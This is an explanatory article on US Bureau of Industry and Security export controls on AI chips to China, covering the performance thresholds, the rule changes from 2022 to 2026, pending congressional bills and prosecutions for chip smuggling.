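# The Bureau of Industry and Security and US export controls on AI chips

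## How BIS limits the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has been best known for limiting China's access to AI chips, the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of an annual defence bill. BIS uses that power through a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act lets it change those rules without the notice and public comment that US agencies normally have to allow, which helps to explain why the policy on China has tightened and loosened so abruptly.

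Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders an A100, an AI chip from the American designer Nvidia. Nvidia first looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code called an ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, and exporting either to China requires a licence. Nvidia must also check how the buyer will use the chip and whether the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. Unless an exception applies, Nvidia then applies for a licence, and Commerce reviews the application with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The officials either weigh it case by case or start from a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal.

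TSMC makes Nvidia's A100 in Taiwan, so the chip can be shipped to China without entering the United States. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. Under the version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if its performance meets the 3A090 limits, the seller knows that it is going to China, and it is the direct product of either specified US technology or software or a plant whose major equipment was itself made directly from such technology or software. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, and chip designers depend on American design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip made in Taiwan.

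### The rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS applied these powers to China's entire advanced chip industry. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives mostly military reasons. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems, and was using AI to track its citizens without regard for their rights. BIS also noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it did not give commercial rivalry as a reason.

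A chip came under 3A090 only if it met two thresholds. The first was for processing speed. The chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800. Multiplying by bit length makes rates at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The second threshold was for the speed of the chip's links to other chips, which had to reach 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on many chips that constantly exchange data, so fast links were a reasonable sign that a chip was built for that work.

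Nvidia's data sheet gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992, and the chip's links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Judging by these figures, BIS very likely set its limits to cover this chip.

In the same rule, BIS also required a licence for items bound for any Chinese "supercomputer", which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power (100 million billion operations a second), or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. It also required licences for more foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the supercomputing centres and the surveillance firms Dahua and Megvii.

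For chip factories, BIS controlled particular machines by type and also, more broadly, any item subject to the EAR that the seller knew would go to an advanced factory in China. "Advanced" meant one of three products:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below;
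- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS also restricted the people who install and repair chipmaking equipment. "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, now needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China even when the goods involved had no American content. Earlier controls on US persons had generally applied only when the person knew of a prohibited military use. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research to the defence industry, had made such knowledge too hard to obtain. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial, but BIS reviewed applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

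### Why BIS dropped link speed

The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The A800 needed no licence, although its processing speed was unchanged at 4,992 on BIS's scale. Nvidia later did the same with the faster H100 and sold the result as the H800. The slower links somewhat slowed the largest training runs, but for much other work the chips were about as good as the originals.

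In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the test. It kept the processing measure, now under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure:

- TPP = trillions of operations per second x bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The area counts only silicon made with the newer three-dimensional transistors. The density limit is meant to stop companies from getting around the TPP limit by cutting one large chip into three small ones, each with a TPP of about 1,700, and selling them together. A small chip made with the same technology does as much computing per square millimetre as a large one. An A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0, and a third of an A100 would have the same density.

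BIS set the main limit at a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 combined with a density of 5.92. The A800 already exceeded this limit. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips after notifying BIS, unless BIS objected.

Nvidia also designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 x 16 = 2,368, which is 32 short of the lower tier. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would also have brought it under the controls. Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's, so the chip is better at this work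 than its TPP suggests.

### Memory, machines and foundries

BIS first controlled memory as a component in December 2024, when it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. China's own AI chips need HBM, and two South Korean firms and one American firm made nearly all of the world's supply. BIS set the limit at two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. The same package placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment made abroad, but exempted countries with comparable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands.

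Two months earlier, the research firm TechInsights had taken apart an AI processor from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and found silicon made by TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and could not lawfully order such chips. The silicon matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which denied doing business with Huawei. The discovery exposed another weakness, in how contract manufacturers, or foundries, screened orders. A foundry receives a design and the customer's description of it, and may have no good way to tell who will end up with the chip.

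BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, issued in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The foundry rule shifted the burden of proof to the foundry, which must now presume that any logic chip at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below is a controlled AI chip under 3A090, whatever the customer calls it. The foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry itself or a BIS-approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An A100 has about 54 billion.) Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a manufacturer can estimate it without trusting the customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns data centres abroad, also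 narrows the ways in which manufacturers can clear chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised.

### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Every earlier change had tightened the controls, and in April 2025 the government tightened them again by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence for China. BIS can do this without a new public rule by notifying a company that a particular sale needs permission, which the EAR call the "is informed" process. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

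Three months later the administration changed its mind and told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that, in return, Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under licence. The arrangement was legally strange, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. By late August the government had not published a regulation to put the deal into effect.

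Few sales followed, mainly because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. The regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

The next relaxation was much larger. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a client note on JD Supra. BIS put the policy into the EAR on 15 January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The table compares the manufacturers' data-sheet figures with these limits.

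| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 990 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
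| AMD MI325X | about 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 qualifies easily, and the MI325X barely does. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, meets neither requirement. But the H200 still has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked from export to China nine months earlier.

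The exporter must show that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. For each product, it may send China no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch, measured in total TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the A800 was, would have an allowance of zero. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list the remote users it expects in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

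Before any shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must test a sample in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore now enter the United States on their way to China, which allows the US government to charge an import tariff. The 25% charge is not in the BIS rule but comes from a separate tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff increase took place in parallel and applied to chips with the same performance thresholds. At least in form, a tax on imports avoids the constitutional problem raised by the 15% deal.

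BIS reviews applications case by case when a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen, but still presumes denial if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country. The drafters may have wanted every sale to go through an American laboratory and American customs, but a security argument for the difference is harder to see.

BIS gave only a brief public justification for the change. In a press statement, its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software will be slower to move to Huawei's, and that Nvidia can spend the revenue on research. This works only if Chinese companies buy the chips, which was in doubt from the start. When BIS released the rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export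 Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, that China was "rejecting" the H200. Beijing most likely wanted to keep the demand for its own chipmakers.

The Reform Act keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders have to infer what BIS has licensed and Nvidia has shipped. By December 2026 the trade in H200s had stopped. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia no longer sells the chip under its licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But Faisal also reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

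### The affiliates rule and the defence bill

BIS has also loosened its control over buyers. The Entity List applies only to the organisations it names, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule counts their combined stakes, so it covers a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. China protested, and in November 2025 BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will come back into force unless BIS acts again.

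Members of Congress have grown impatient with these reversals, and several now want to put the limits into statute, where BIS cannot lift them by itself. They are using the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act. A scandal in November over the ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China improved the new bill's chances. House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia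 chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Faisal describes it, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes denial for those chips, so the bill would change little at first. But during the ban no administration could loosen the restriction, as this one did for the H200 with a rule that took effect the day it was published. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, so H200 sales would remain possible, but each licence would carry a political risk. Two other parts of the package cover chips outside China. One would limit remote access to them, and the other, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track where their chips go.

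The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment, is the measure that American allies have most reason to worry about. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines that Chinese factories cannot easily replace, and the December 2024 exemptions left control of those machines largely to the Dutch and Japanese governments. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators have replaced its flat ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get US permission. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and a factory that loses both will eventually lose output from equipment it bought legally. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

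Beijing has attacked the package as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chinese government turned down Nvidia's H200, but it has more reason to object to limits on equipment, because a country that wants its own chip industry can do without Nvidia's processors more easily than without ASML's machines.

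Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. As of 4 December, the leaders of the two chambers had not released the combined text. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it, and its terms could change again before then.

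## How BIS controls AI chips outside China

A Chinese AI company that cannot import a Blackwell chip directly may still get access to one through another country. A dealer in Malaysia can buy the chip legally and resell it to China. The company can have a subsidiary in Singapore buy it. Or the company can rent computing power over the internet from a foreign data centre, which lets it use the chip without owning or moving it. BIS has required a licence for resale to China since 2022 and for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. Renting remained legal until November 2026.

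The Biden administration tried to deal with all of this at once by requiring licenses for chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration abandoned that scheme and, 18 months later, issued a narrower rule that depends mainly on who uses the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and then made large exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based:

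- Companies from 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the UK, could generally buy chips without a licence once they had certified that they would meet certain conditions.
- For Macau and Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, the existing restrictions stayed in place. The list includes China, Russia and Iran.
- Every other country, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil, could have chips up to a national cap.

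The cap was 790 million TPP per country for the period from 2025 to 2027 as a whole. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse licences after that. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave the United States suitable security assurances. Each buyer could also make small orders without a licence, up to a total of 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. These orders did not count towards the cap because BIS counted only licensed exports.

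Trusted data-centre operators could get far more chips. An American or allied company could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which let it build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which gave each company a separate allowance in each country. This allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000) in 2027. It did not count against the national cap, so a single approved company could eventually install more than six times the cap for the whole country. BIS chose the figures to keep these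 operators about a year behind the largest clusters that frontier developers would need.

The rule was also the first to control AI models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Under a new code, ECCN 4E091, BIS required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with a presumption of denial for exports outside the allied group. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal those. Foreign customers could still use the most advanced models through apps and other online services.

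With this rule, BIS was concerned about large clusters anywhere, whereas it had previously worried about even small numbers of chips reaching China. BIS argued that thieves or smugglers could get chips and model weights out of even a trusted company in an allied country, and that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide licence requirement would at least show the government where the chips were going. BIS also accepted that foreign companies needed chips to benefit from AI and that American developers might have to build abroad, so the rule had many exceptions.

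Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and argued it would weaken American companies without making the country safer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the capped group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. The European Commission objected that the rule split the EU's single market, since only 10 of the 27 member states were on the allied list. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicted bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states, which are on NATO's front line. CSIS did not expect Huawei to fill the gap soon, because Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia. CSIS saw a greater risk in how the capped countries would adapt over the longer term.

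### Two days before the deadline

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said it would have stifled American innovation with burdensome new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Both took a year and a half, and in the meantime the rule remained in the EAR, though officials had orders to ignore it.

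Many of its conditions survived in individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) observes that the new administration applied much the same security and customer checks country by country or case by case. But it dropped the limit on quantity. In November 2025, Commerce approved sales of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, up to 35,000 for each company. Even at the TPP of the older B200, about 36,000 per chip, a full order would total about 1.26 billion TPP, well over the abandoned cap for an entire country.

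### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent began in November 2023 in § 744.23 of the EAR. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved it into § 742.6 as part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement without repealing the rule, exporters faced the more serious problem of working out whether the older requirement still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy Blackwell chips without a licence.

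On 31 May 2026, BIS wrote in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS also wrote that the policy of non-enforcement covered only buyers with neither a headquarters nor an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Bona fide" data-centre operators did not, "until further notice", have to stop using chips they already had, it added.

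Critics took the guidance as an admission that the controls had a gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap a "HUGE problem" and said Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale", GMA Network reported. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023".

BIS can reasonably argue that it never meant to drop the older requirement. But in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's description at the time, BIS told officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule or its licence requirements, and made no exception for the older requirement, which the rule had only moved. An exporter's lawyer could have concluded that the requirement still applied or that it didn't, and BIS did not clarify this for a year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the number of chips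 exported because of this gap as unclear, and BIS has not published a figure.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These controls did not affect the renting of computing power. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

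BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the rule are the same AI chips as before.

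The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen this happen before. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. BIS still has to process the licences and enforce the rule.

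The central provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP:

- 12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 / 36,000 = about 330 B200s

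Suppose a data-centre company in Osaka orders 5,000 B200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 36 million, three times the threshold, so a supplier that knows of the plan needs a licence. BIS will review the application case by case. If the Osaka company makes its deal with Alibaba only after the chips arrive, it must get the licence itself, because a change in an item's use counts as a "transfer" within a foreign country under the EAR, even if the item stays where it is.

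The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centres" to prevent a provider from staying below the limit by, for example, giving a Chinese customer 700 H100s in each of ten buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also has no minimum share of American content, so a controlled chip stays controlled when it is put into a foreign-made server.

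Chips used for "commercial recommender systems" are exempt from the data-centre requirement. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next, and the drafters considered them a smaller threat to national security. The exception may be hard to police. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An operator that rents 5,000 chips to ByteDance for recommendations would need a way to check that ByteDance had not moved them to training.

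Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the government's main leverage over these companies appears to be their need for next-generation chips.

### Five countries, and chips that Chinese companies design

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The rule also restores the pre-Diffusion Rule licence requirements for many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

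Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The data-centre provision would still apply if Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier for BIS to supervise. It also gives them a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data-centre markets, which the governments of the five countries will probably notice.

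Commerce has threatened import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade ministry had promised not to let anyone use the country to get around the controls. By 26 November, Nvidia had reportedly blocked server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries while it and its partners worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

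The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. Under the foundry rule of January 2025, designers approved by BIS could use a data sheet to overcome the presumption that their chips were controlled. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) notes that the approved list consisted mainly of Western multinationals. Other designers had to rely on routes such as a transistor count. The new rule closes some of those routes to designers based in, or with a parent company in, places where AI chips need a licence. This gives BIS more chances to examine an order before a Chinese designer can use a foundry in a third country.

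Finally, the rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts remain: an exception for companies that make or store chips abroad, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Without that reach, the new controls would not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### The two designs compared

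| | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Remote-access rule (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where chips need a licence | All, with exceptions for companies from 18 allies | Those covered before the Diffusion Rule, plus five more |
| National cap | 790 million TPP outside the allied group | None |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Allied buyers had to certify that they would not rent out enough to train a controlled model | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, in any foreign country |
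| American cloud companies | At most 7% of computing power in any one country outside the allied group | Exempt from the five-country requirement |
| Unpublished model weights | Licence needed from 10^26 training operations | No control |

The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power most countries could build up, even for their own hospitals and universities. The 2026 rule lets India or Poland build as much as it can afford, and the only test is whether Chinese companies will use it. This is much easier on friendly governments and addresses their main diplomatic complaint about the earlier rule. But it depends on operators knowing their customers, because nobody can tell from a shipment of chips who will be using them remotely a year later. BIS could have checked a national cap by adding up the licences it had issued.

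The rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Ownership can still be hard to trace when a large operator sells to a smaller cloud company that sells to a start-up with investors in Shenzhen. A company that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore may also fall outside the test, unless its ultimate parent remains in China. Supporters can reply that exporters of H200s to China already have to ensure that their buyers screen remote users, and that large computing contracts are valuable enough to justify some investigation.

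The threshold is also arguably too low. The rule's stated target is computing power that can train or run advanced models. At peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights, and real training runs are considerably slower. The limit therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model. It is easier to defend as a limit on running models, which takes far fewer chips, and as a precaution against customers who split a large order among several unconnected providers.

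### Chips, services and the Remote Access Security Act

The most serious objection is legal. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was none of these. The November rule avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the sale or transfer of a chip to someone who will use it for a rental contract, rather than for the contract itself. BIS has long regulated goods by their intended use, as it did in 2022 with items for Chinese supercomputers, so the legal argument for the rule looks fairly strong for new chips. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

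The argument is weaker for chips already in place. If an operator bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since, it is hard to identify any new export or transfer for BIS to license. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about such arrangements "significant but contestable". Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027, a month before the 90-day deadline.

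The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and the House has since passed it, according to the Associated Press. It would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the Reform Act, so BIS could require a licence for the cloud service itself, regardless of when the operator bought the chips. Opponents of the November rule can argue that Congress would have little need to grant this power if BIS already had it, though defenders can answer that Congress often writes existing agency practice into law.

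The bill would also cover data centres inside the United States. A chip that stays in a Virginia data centre is never exported, so the November rule appears to let a Chinese company rent it. The remote-access measure in the defence package could allow BIS to restrict such rentals, but BIS would still have to write rules to use that power.

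## How chips are smuggled and how BIS enforces its rules

Nvidia sells most of its best chips inside servers that other companies assemble, so it may never deal with the final buyer. Until November 2026, most companies in Malaysia or Thailand could buy those servers without a licence. Most of the smuggling that American prosecutors have described exploits both facts. A front company in South-East Asia orders servers and names itself as the user. A broker then repacks them and sends them to the real buyer in China. The export papers look correct because the first leg of the journey appears to be legal.

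### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, its co-founder; Steven Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers that were really for customers in China. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the South-East Asian company elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

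Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth were diverted. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for South-East Asia from 15 May, which may explain the rush.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that he helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space. They also allege that the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers that looked like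 the real ones. In August 2025 the auditors recorded 2,107 servers there.

*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the eve of a BIS inspection in December 2025, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Replicas can pass such an inspection only if the inspectors count boxes and read labels without switching on the equipment.

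Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). He faces sentencing in September 2027 and must testify if prosecutors ask, which makes him a possible insider witness against Liaw. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the charges against him remain unproven. Chang remains at large.

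Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive argued in March that the accused had deceived the company, and in August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) called the case a major success for federal law enforcement. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's own controls were less successful, as its compliance team noticed the problem but had to stop a group that included a board member.

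### Other prosecutions

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors allege that about 400 A100 chips reached China.

Workers at a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in that case in October 2025. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, which have led to several guilty pleas and judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

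In early October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a California man, with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, Constantin reports. That case and one in Taiwan remain allegations. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip than the B200. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, which would be about 600 chips at the usual eight per server. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees, according to Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*.

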